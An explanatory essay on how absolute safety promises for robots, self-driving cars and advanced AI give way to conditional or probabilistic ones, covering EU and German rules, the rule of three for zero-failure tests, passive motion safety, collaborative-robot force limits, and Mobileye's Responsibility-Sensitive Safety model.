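# Absolute safety promises and how they weaken in practice: robots, self-driving cars and frontier AI

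## What a safety promise can say and what testing can show

Makers of robots, self-driving cars and advanced AI publish statements about the harm their products will not do, as do lawmakers and standards bodies. Some are absolute promises that the machine will not hurt anyone. Others limit how often harm may happen, compare the machine with a person doing the same job, or commit the maker to a way of working. Several makers and lawmakers started with nearly absolute promises and later weakened them. Not all of them did so openly, and not all of the original promises were as absolute as they sounded.

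Safety rules can prohibit danger outright or limit how often a system may fail. Germany's 2022 regulation on autonomous vehicles, the AFGBV, requires that their operation not "endanger the life and limb of persons" (translated by Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*). The software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to meet a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, or on average one failure for every thousand times the system is needed, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*.

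If we read the German requirement literally, one pedestrian in danger in front of one car is enough to show that it has not been met. It is much harder to show that the Sizewell software fails more often than promised. If the software fails at exactly the permitted rate, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand demands is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so one or two failures would not be surprising. Four or more would happen only about 2% of the time, so an inspector who counted four would have good reason to think the true rate is higher than promised. At ten demands a year, the inspector would need a century of records to cover a thousand demands.

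### Risk, and what remains of it

Much of the vocabulary of safety engineering comes from a guide that ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, wrote for people who draft safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after measures to reduce it. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 text in July 2025.

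A car in city traffic always carries the hazard of hitting a pedestrian. That hazard can lead to harm when the car makes an error, such as braking too late, with a pedestrian close by. According to Nolte and colleagues, the probability of harm depends on how often the car makes such errors, how much of its time it spends near pedestrians, and how often someone or something still averts the collision. Better sensors and lower speeds improve these numbers but bring none of them to zero, and only a car that stays parked has no residual risk of this kind.

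*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) puts the same idea in a formula. Each scenario that a machine could meet scores 1 if the machine fails and 0 if it does not. The residual risk is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely each scenario is. An absolute guarantee requires a score of 0 in every scenario, including those that nobody has thought of. A promise about a rate requires only that the average stay below some threshold, so the machine can fail in some scenarios. He, Fan and colleagues know of no one who can yet establish that a self-driving car will never crash on real roads.

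Somebody has to decide that the remaining risk is small enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, leaves this decision to a "risk owner", who either accepts the risk or spends more on reducing it. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The ISO/IEC definition of safety also depends on such a decision, because it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that is accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. A product can therefore stop being safe without changing, because society has become less willing to accept the risk or a cheap improvement has come on the market.

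### Two senses of "safe"

Nolte and colleagues reviewed the rules for automated driving at UN and EU level and in Germany and the UK. They sorted the rules' notions of safety into absolute ones, which assume no risk of any kind, and relative ones, which allow some accepted level of risk. They found that engineers generally use the word in the relative sense. Engineering standards refer to the probability of harm, which only makes sense if complex systems are expected to fail now and then. Other disciplines and the general public "may tend towards" the absolute sense. ISO/IEC make the same point about the public and call the absolute reading a misunderstanding. They advise drafters to avoid the word where possible, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

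The evidence about the public is thinner than the evidence about engineers. Nolte and colleagues cite no survey and rely on dictionaries, one of which explains safety as not being "in danger or at risk". Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, studied how people use the words and found that "safe" often appears in the comparative form "safer", which they count as evidence against an all-or-nothing meaning. Still, a parent who shops for a safer child seat may take the sentence "this seat is safe" as a promise that the child will come to no harm. Counting comparatives can't settle whether people read it that way, which would take a study that asked them what they understand by a flat claim of safety.

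Lawmakers also mix the two senses. The AFGBV requires the authorities to revoke a vehicle's permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", but they can never be ruled out for a vehicle on a public road. Another paragraph of the regulation requires only that the vehicle not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the strict passages, taken at face value, prohibit the vehicles that the regulation is meant to permit.

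An absolute guarantee is a promise that a stated harm will not happen, so it allows no residual risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses "absolute" in a different sense. Its "absolute safety claim" is that a system is acceptably safe for a specified purpose, as opposed to safer than some other system, which allows for some residual risk.

### Five forms of safety standard

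| Form | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute guarantee | The stated harm never happens | An autonomous vehicle must not endanger life and limb (Germany's AFGBV) |
| Conditional guarantee | The harm never happens as long as listed assumptions are true | A robot arm will not touch a worker, provided that nobody nearby moves faster than two metres a second (an invented case) |
| Probabilistic target | The rate of harm or failure stays below a stated figure | An aircraft's flight control fails at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
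| Comparison with humans | The machine does at least as well as people at the same task | Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024) |
| Duty of conduct or disclosure | The maker takes certain steps or publishes certain facts, whatever the outcome | A firm accused of giving misleading safety information can plead "due diligence" (same Act) |

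Suppose that a car injures a cyclist. Under an absolute guarantee, the injury alone shows that the maker broke its promise. Under a conditional guarantee, investigators must also check whether the assumptions held. If the cyclist moved faster than the proof allowed for, the maker's theorem is still true despite the injury. If the maker promised a rate, investigators must consider this injury together with all the others and the distance that the fleet has driven. If it promised a comparison with human drivers, they also need a reliable injury rate for human drivers on similar roads. Under a duty of conduct, they must examine what the maker did, and it may owe the cyclist nothing if it took the care that a reasonable person would take.

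A common version of the comparison with humans is positive risk balance, which requires a system to cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. Car engineers more often speak of the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) observe that people in the industry often assume a positive risk balance ensures the absence of unreasonable risk, but the two researchers doubt that it does. A fleet could reduce total injuries and still have a specific, repeatable defect. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, pursues such defects and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall record.

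### What a clean test record can prove

A maker who wants to support any promise about outcomes will sooner or later point to tests in which nothing went wrong. How much such a record proves is a matter of short arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the system fails in one trial. The chance that it passes is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable fluke. So look for the value of p at which a clean run would still happen one time in twenty:

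(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

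After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.003, or one failure in about 330 uses. After 1,000,000 clean trials it is 0.000003, or one in about 330,000. More clean trials lower the bound but never bring it to zero. A system that fails once in a million uses will pass a thousand trials 99.9% of the time, and a perfect system will pass them every time, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the trial results. Failures that the tests missed then appear in large-scale use. A thousand clean trials followed by a million uses are compatible with about 3,000 failures, as are a million clean trials followed by a billion uses.

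Statisticians know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. The paper calculated the bound for published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

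The bound is a worst case and a poor estimate of the likely rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that analysts should start from what they already know, for instance about similar systems, and report the whole range of plausible rates. This is sound advice for someone making their own decision, but the result is harder to trust when the analyst works for the company that made the promise, because it depends partly on what the company believed beforehand. The rule of three needs no such input, so it is useful for checking other people's claims.

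The trials must be independent of one another and resemble real use. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) sets out the strict conditions this involves. The inputs must come in the same mix as in future use, the chance of failure must stay constant, no trial may affect the next, and the testers must notice every failure. Ladkin describes software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the normal function routinely fails. A supplier's operating history will usually contain no example of this mode, so a new customer whose equipment produces that combination will see failures that do not appear in the history. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals in any way, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on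 a GPS jammer.

A test cannot itself show whether it resembles real use, as Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out about tests of AI agents in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Kaur (2026) finds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean test results for AI models in general are informative about common harms but provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

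Testing cannot confirm very low failure rates in a practical amount of time, even when every assumption holds. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. With one unit on test, the expected wait for a single failure is over 1.1 million years; with 10,000 units it is 114 years. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem, measured in miles. Repairing faults as they appear does not solve it. In one experiment that the paper reanalyses, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. On the same trend, it would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those faults alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. Each repair also produces a new program, so failure-free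 runs of the old one no longer strictly count as evidence.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, raises a different worry about rates, which more testing would not remove. The calculation may be wrong, or the system may fail in a way that nobody foresaw. The Titanic could stay afloat with four of its sixteen watertight compartments flooded, and it carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing calculation that a new ship is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would be a waste of money, and argues that a good engineer would still include them. A stated rate covers only the failures included in the model, so a reader of the promise should want to know what protects people if other failures occur.

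### Telling a quiet weakening from an open one

Anyone who accuses a maker of quietly weakening a safety promise is claiming that the promise became weaker and that the maker was not open about the change. Both claims need checking against the texts.

A revised safety promise is weaker than the original if some event would have broken the old promise but would not break the new one. If a company goes from "no one will be injured" to "fewer injuries than human drivers cause", a single injury is such an event. If no such event exists, the new promise is no weaker, even if its text is longer. A promise can also weaken by covering fewer kinds of harm. Hansson asks "safe against what?" and gives the example of a bridge, whose designers are responsible for a collapse but usually not for people who dive off it. A promise that once covered both and now covers only collapse is weaker even if every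 number in it is the same.

A safety term can change in meaning while its wording stays the same. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is a likely example. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 defines "unreasonable" by society's moral concepts, while UN Regulation No. 157 defines it by comparison with a competent and careful human driver. An EU regulation of 2022 also uses that comparison but, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core*, has the manufacturer define the acceptance criteria for the residual risk. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, so whoever writes the safety case decides what the word means, as Koopman and Widen note. A term can also become stricter. The 2022 EU regulation took over the term "functional safety" but dropped the restriction to electrical and electronic faults, so, read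 literally, the term covers hazards from every source.

Announcing a change is separate from giving reasons for it. The foreword to the ISO/IEC guide openly lists its main differences from the 1999 edition, including the replacement of "harmful event" with "hazardous event", but does not explain why. A maker could also have excellent reasons for a change and tell nobody. The word "quiet" would then describe only the failure to tell people, not the reasons for the change.

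Finally, the original text may already have contained the exception. The AFGBV includes both the sentence about life and limb and a paragraph that measures vehicles against the general risk of local traffic. Someone who knew only the sentence might suspect a retreat on later seeing German authorities license vehicles that carry some risk. In such a case, it is fair to complain that the prominent sentence overstated the promise in the full text, but this was true from the day of publication.

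## Robots that must not injure people

European law sets an absolute aim for the safety of machinery, including factory robot arms. The 2006 Machinery Directive, in the 2019 consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, requires protective measures to aim "to eliminate any risk" throughout a machine's life, including dismantling and scrapping. It then lists three steps that the manufacturer must take in order, the last of which is needed only if some risk remains. Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the Directive and is also on EUR-Lex, keeps the aim and the three steps but rewords the step on design.

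| | Machinery Directive (2006) | Regulation 2023/1230 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "eliminate any risk" | "eliminate any risk" |
| Design | "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" | "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks" |
| Protection | "take the necessary protective measures in relation to risks that cannot be eliminated" | Same wording |
| Information | "inform users of the residual risks" that the protective measures leave | Same wording |

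A robot maker might choose weaker motors and rounded edges, put up a fence, and then warn in the manual that the wrist joint can still trap a finger.

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date the EU corrected from 14 January. There is no transitional period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA). Manufacturers must therefore follow the Directive for anything they put on the market up to 19 January 2027.

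The new wording is no weaker than the old. Under the Directive's "eliminate or reduce", a manufacturer might have defended only reducing a hazard that it could have designed out. The Regulation permits reduction only where elimination is impossible. The Directive was never an absolute guarantee either. Its general principles accept that the state of the art may make the objectives unattainable, in which case the machine must approach them as far as possible. The Regulation repeats this almost word for word. Juncker (2022) writes in *Integrating safety in machine design* that an absolute ban on residual risk would have been unrealistic.

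The Directive also says that sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety. A brochure that says a robot cannot hurt anyone would contradict a manual that lists the robot's residual risks. Under the Regulation, a machine can meet every safety requirement and still present a risk. National authorities must then make the company remove the risk, or withdraw or recall the product.

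EU lawmakers openly removed some protection in 2026. The AI Act had placed AI safety components in machinery under its high-risk rules, with binding duties on matters such as data governance and cybersecurity. An amending law agreed in May, the Digital Omnibus, removed machinery from those rules, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. The official reason for the removal was to avoid duplicate rules, but Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, reply that the AI Act already had ways to prevent this.

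In one hypothetical case, a forklift's AI brake fails to recognise the driver's colleague and leaves no record of why. The existing Regulation covers part of this case. If a machine's behaviour evolves through learning, its control system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the records are only for showing a national authority that the machine conforms, and only when the authority gives reasons for its request, so the forklift driver might never see them.

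### Why a robot cannot promise never to collide

A manufacturer might go beyond what the law requires and promise that its mobile robot will never collide with anyone. Roboticists have explained why no one can keep that promise around people who move freely.

A collision becomes certain before it happens. *The region of inevitable collision*, a passage in a textbook on robot planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle that is 2 metres from a large wall and travelling at 100 km/h. It will hit the wall in about 0.07 seconds, whatever the controller does. Fraichard and Asama's 2004 paper *Inevitable collision states* named such situations, in which every path the robot could still follow ends in a collision. The state includes speed as well as position, because a robot at the same spot could stop if it were moving slowly. A robot that never collides must stay out of all these states, so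 checking that the way ahead is clear at this moment isn't enough.

To work out which states make a collision inevitable, the controller needs to know where everything else will be. Fraichard, of the French research institute Inria, reports that with an accurate model of the future his group could design robots with "absolute motion safety", meaning that no collision ever takes place, but nobody has such a model for people.

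A cautious controller could instead allow for people going anywhere they can reach. Someone who walks at up to 1.6 metres a second in an unknown direction could be anywhere within 1.6 metres after one second and anywhere within 8 metres after five, an area of about 200 square metres. With only a few people, these areas can cover a workshop floor and leave no path that is certain to stay free. The controller must also allow for someone standing behind every corner that the robot's sensors can't see around. Even parking the robot doesn't rule out a collision, since a person can walk into it.

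The alternative is to estimate how likely people are to be in each place. Fraichard accepts that this suits the real world well, but it gives no formal guarantee, because the controller can only make a collision less likely.

In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) therefore settled for a weaker promise, that the robot will be at rest if a collision takes place. They call this passive motion safety. Fraichard's motto for this approach is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing."

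The weaker promise is provable because the controller only has to look ahead until the robot has stopped. Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and can slow down by 1.5 metres a second every second. Ignoring reaction time, it stops in one second, after travelling 0.75 metres. A walking person covers up to 1.6 metres in that second. As long as the nearest person, or the nearest corner that could hide one, is more than 2.35 metres away, the robot can stop before anyone reaches it. If the corner is only 1.5 metres away, the robot must already have slowed to about 1.06 metres a second. The controller repeats this check many times a second and brakes whenever the next movement would leave too little room to stop.

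This guarantee holds only if the brakes work, the sensors detect everyone in view, and nobody moves faster than the assumed speed, so it does not cover a worker who runs round a corner at 4 metres a second.

Even when the assumptions hold, the promise leaves out some serious accidents. For example, a robot may stop directly in front of a forklift that has no time to brake. In *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer address this with a stronger property, "passive friendly safety", which also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid the collision. A robot with no rear sensors cannot be sure of stopping before something hits it from behind, so *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), by the same three researchers and a fourth, narrows the promise. It makes the robot responsible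 only for collisions inside its field of vision and relies on everyone outside that field to keep clear.

In *SafeGuardPF*, Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2016) mathematically verified a controller and ran it on a small wheeled robot. They explain passive safety as a guarantee that collisions cannot occur "if the robot is to blame", by which they mean that the robot is at rest in any collision. Most people would still blame a robot that stops in a forklift's path. Proofs of safe driving also depend on who counts as responsible.

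Bouraine and colleagues state openly in their abstract that absolute motion safety is impossible to guarantee in general, and that they have chosen a weaker standard. Fraichard adds that no collisions would happen if every moving thing met this weaker standard. That could be arranged in a warehouse containing only robots, but not in one where people also work.

### How hard a robot may hit

Factories traditionally kept robots behind fences, where they could touch nobody, and opening the gate stopped the robot. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, also covers robots that share space with people. One permitted method is to measure the distance to the nearest person and stop the robot before contact, usually on the assumption that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. This is close to passive motion safety. Another method lets the moving robot touch people but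 limits the force of contact.

ISO published the force limits in 2016 in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It moved the specification's content into ISO 10218 when it revised that standard in 2025. The revised standard refers to collaborative "applications" instead of collaborative "robots" because safety depends on the whole installation, including whether the arm holds a soft gripper or a knife.

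The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz with 100 healthy adults. At each of 29 points on the body, an instrument pressed with increasing force until the volunteer reported pain. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the recorded thresholds, so three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached it. Pain begins well before injury, so the limits leave a margin against real harm, but contact within them can still hurt. The limits are also based on healthy adults, and a robot in a private home may bump into a small child or a frail grandparent.

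Force limits, which come from a separate review of the literature, apply alongside the pressure limits. A robot that pins a person against something may press on the chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. If the person is free to move away, the limit doubles to 280 newtons, because the body tolerates a brief knock better than a lasting squeeze. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face, and the installer must prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable.

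An installer needs to turn the force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). The energy available in the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed at which robot and person approach each other. The letter μ stands for a combined mass, which depends on the effective mass of the body part (m_H) and of the robot (m_R):

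1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

If the spring absorbs all the energy of the collision, the two amounts are equal:

F²/(2k) = ½μv²

v = F/√(μk)

The published values for the chest are a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. The specification counts half of a robot's moving parts plus its load, so for a robot with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load, m_R is 15 kilograms and μ is about 10.9 kilograms. The square root of 10.9 × 25,000 is about 522, and 280 divided by 522 gives a maximum speed of 0.54 metres a second, a third of walking pace. Because v is the speed of approach, the arm must move more slowly than this when a person steps towards it.

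The installer must also check the pressure. The limit for a brief knock to the breastbone is 240 newtons per square centimetre, so at the maximum force the contact area must be at least 1.2 square centimetres. A screwdriver tip would fail this check at a speed acceptable for a robot's padded elbow.

This is a weaker promise than keeping people and robots apart with a fence. A brief knock of 200 newtons to the chest is within the limit, but a rule against all contact would forbid it. ISO announced the change by publishing a specification on the subject, with an annex explaining the basis for the numbers. ISO charges for its standards, so few of the workers who stand next to the robots are likely to have bought a copy.

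All these limits protect people only while the electronics that enforce them work, and the standards set a probabilistic target for those electronics. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required "performance level d" as the default for safety functions such as speed limits and protective stops, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition sets the required level function by function. If 10,000 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year, they accumulate 40 million hours, so one failure per million hours would mean 40 dangerous failures a year. Most of these would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone within reach and a movement that the failed function should have stopped.

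Engineers calculate such a rate from the known failure rates of parts like relays and sensors, because measuring it by observing robots would take too long. By the rule of three, supporting the figure at 95% confidence would require three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years with one robot. Engineers usually also build two channels, so that one can stop the robot if the other fails.

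### Humanoids fall when the power goes off

Fences, passive motion safety and protective stops all rely on a stopped robot being harmless. So does the Regulation, which requires a normal stop to end with the power to the motors cut off. It also requires machinery to be stable enough not to overturn or fall. An arm bolted to the floor can satisfy both requirements, but a two-legged humanoid stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance, so it will probably topple if they lose power while it is standing.

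The fall can be much more violent than any contact the force limits permit. At the chest limit of 280 newtons, the spring in the formula stores about 1.6 joules. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, 300 times as much. Even a hundredth of that energy would be three times the permitted amount if it went into the chest of someone underneath.

The Regulation allows other ways of stopping. The motors may stay powered after a stop if operation requires it and the machine monitors the stopped condition. An emergency stop may also trigger "safeguard movements", which a humanoid could use to crouch or kneel before its motors switch off. But crouching takes power and a working controller, and a humanoid with a broken battery cable may have no time to kneel. The Regulation also requires that an interruption of the power supply not lead to a hazardous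 situation, so the maker would have to provide backup power, keep people out of falling distance, or argue that the state of the art allows nothing better.

ISO has begun work on a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, which was still a working draft in 2025. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. In early warehouse deployments, Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, kept its humanoid Digit in areas separated from workers, so safety still depended on keeping people away from the robot, much as it had with the fenced arms of earlier decades.

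A designer can calculate how a robot falls, but cannot predict everything that a robot will learn to do if it keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can fully align such robots with human values, because people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, the values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions. Van Lier and colleagues also object to the usual response, which is to align the robot as closely as possible, because even a very closely aligned robot could learn something unacceptable.

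They compare the task with building a playground. Children will fall, so the builder limits the height of the climbing frame and puts soft ground under it. For robots, they propose that the remaining risk of harm must be limited and justified, and that its assessment must stay open to revision. Force limits suit the first requirement well because a separate safety controller can enforce them whatever the robot has learned, but they don't prevent harm that involves little force, such as a learning robot handing someone the wrong medicine.

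Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. The lawsuit concerns what Figure did with its own safety plans. According to the complaint, Gruendel warned the company's leaders that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. He alleges that Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct and best documented warnings. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. Gruendel asked for damages and a jury trial.

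The complaint also alleges that Figure presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, who went on to fund the company, and then gutted the plan the same month the investment round closed. If that is true, the company weakened a safety commitment after others had relied on it. A court could test the allegation by comparing the plan the investors saw with the one Figure kept, and asking whether anyone told the investors about the difference.

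## Proofs of safety for driving and for AI

A mobile robot in a workshop can keep a provable promise of safety by stopping before anyone reaches it. A self-driving car can't rely on this on a motorway, because stopping in the middle lane endangers the people behind it. In 2017 three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a different promise for self-driving cars that they could also prove. Several AI researchers have since proposed proofs of safety for the most advanced AI. Both groups offer conditional guarantees, so the value of each guarantee depends on its assumptions.

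### A car that never causes an accident

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, write that they would like to guarantee zero accidents but that this is impossible. Their example is a car surrounded by others on a motorway, which has nowhere to go if one of them swerves. Under their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), they instead promise that the car will never cause an accident and will allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

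Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to express the legal duty of care in mathematics. Drivers must by law take reasonable care, and courts decide what that means in each crash. RSS puts numbers on five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

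For the first rule, the number is a safe following distance. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs a moment to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. The safe gap is the rear car's total stopping distance minus the front car's:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The least braking the rear car will apply afterwards is b_r, and the hardest braking expected from the front car is b_f. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

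In one example, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², and braking is 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Travel at the starting speed during the response time | 15.0 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra travel because the rear car is accelerating | 0.4 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) | Rear car's braking distance, from 31.5 m/s | 124.0 m |
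| v_f²/(2·b_f) | Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 56.3 m |
| d | Safe gap | about 83 m |

The two-second rule gives a gap of 60 metres at this speed. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe gap halves to 42 metres.

Induction over time proves that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap, so the gap must fall below d before any crash. Once that happens, the car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula for d ensures that this prevents a collision even if the front car brakes at the full b_f. The car therefore gets through the first dangerous period without a collision, and the same argument covers the next one. When several cars are nearby, the car works out its response to each separately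 and obeys the strictest limit.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion, to repeat the proof for cars driving in line. The model can also supervise software that nobody could verify. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which the ordinary driving software stays in control while the gap is safe. A much simpler controller takes over when the gap gets too short, and hands back control once there is some margin. The proof then only has to cover the simple controller and the switch.

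### What the promise leaves out

In the example, the rear car assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres instead of 56. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), despite having done everything the model requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails in this case. They could assume harder braking, but at the extreme the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep a gap of 139 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to choose the assumed values.

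The model also makes assumptions about pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible. The car is also allowed to assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly run into the road. It must brake once it sees the child, but if it can't stop in time and the child dies, the promise has not been broken.

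Some crashes are nobody's fault under the model. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and a second car following it, blocked by traffic alongside, hits the stationary vehicle. The second car was allowed to assume that the first was keeping a safe distance, and the first car did not hit anything. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would happen if everyone followed the rules. As with Fraichard's mobile robots, the difficulty is that not everyone will.

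The introduction to the 2017 paper openly states the move from "no accidents" to "no accidents that the car causes" and explains the reason for it. Mobileye's public statement on safety is easier to misread. It sets a goal of "zero events" for the part of the system that makes driving decisions, where "events" means accidents that the car causes. A customer who misses that qualification may expect a car that never crashes.

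### Sensors bring a probability back

The formula uses the distance to the car in front, so a car that has failed to detect a stationary lorry can't keep a safe distance from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their car could still cause accidents through hardware faults, software bugs or sensing mistakes. For these they set a probabilistic target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours and assume society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. At the target rate, an American who drives just under 300 hours a year would have one such accident every three million years or more, on average.

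They estimate that confirming this rate by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Reaching 95% confidence would take three times as long, by the rule of three.

They propose a shortcut. Suppose the car has three separate sensing systems and goes by the majority. It then overlooks a danger only if at least two of them overlook it. Let p be the chance that one system does so. If the systems fail independently, a given pair fails together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the total is at most 3p². The car can also see an obstacle that isn't there, which is dangerous if it brakes hard in front of someone. With the same bound for these false alarms, the total is 6p². For failures that are not quite independent, they multiply by a factor c:

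P(dangerous sensing mistake) ≤ 6·c·p²

With c = 1, a total of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 77,000 hours. Testers can therefore check each system separately on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

They argue that c is small because different sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite problem. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but cameras tend to miss objects in fog, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure c. If joint failures were a thousand times more common than independence implies, each system would have to be about 30 times more reliable, and testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. At c = 1, a given pair fails together about once in six billion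 hours, so 100,000 hours of testing will almost certainly contain no joint failure, and would very probably contain none even if c were 1,000.

In its statement, Mobileye still treats the two parts differently, with a failure rate for perception and zero events for driving decisions. It suggests that regulators start by requiring about the same interval between failures as human drivers achieve, which it puts at 500,000 miles. This is far more modest than a thousandfold improvement, but it is poor evidence that the company has lowered its own target, because the figure measures failures rather than deaths and is proposed as a starting point for regulators.

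### Ice, slopes and other people's brakes

The formula also needs braking values that the car may not have. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, part of a joint project to validate RSS. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time.

On a downhill road, a car's maximum deceleration is roughly g(μ·cos θ − sin θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ the grip between tyres and road, and θ the angle of the slope. On dry, level tarmac, μ is near 1 and a car can brake at well over 4 m/s². On ice, μ may be 0.1, and on a 10% downhill slope the two terms then cancel out, so the car can't slow down at all and no following distance is long enough. Tyres have less grip left for braking on bends because they use some of it to turn the car.

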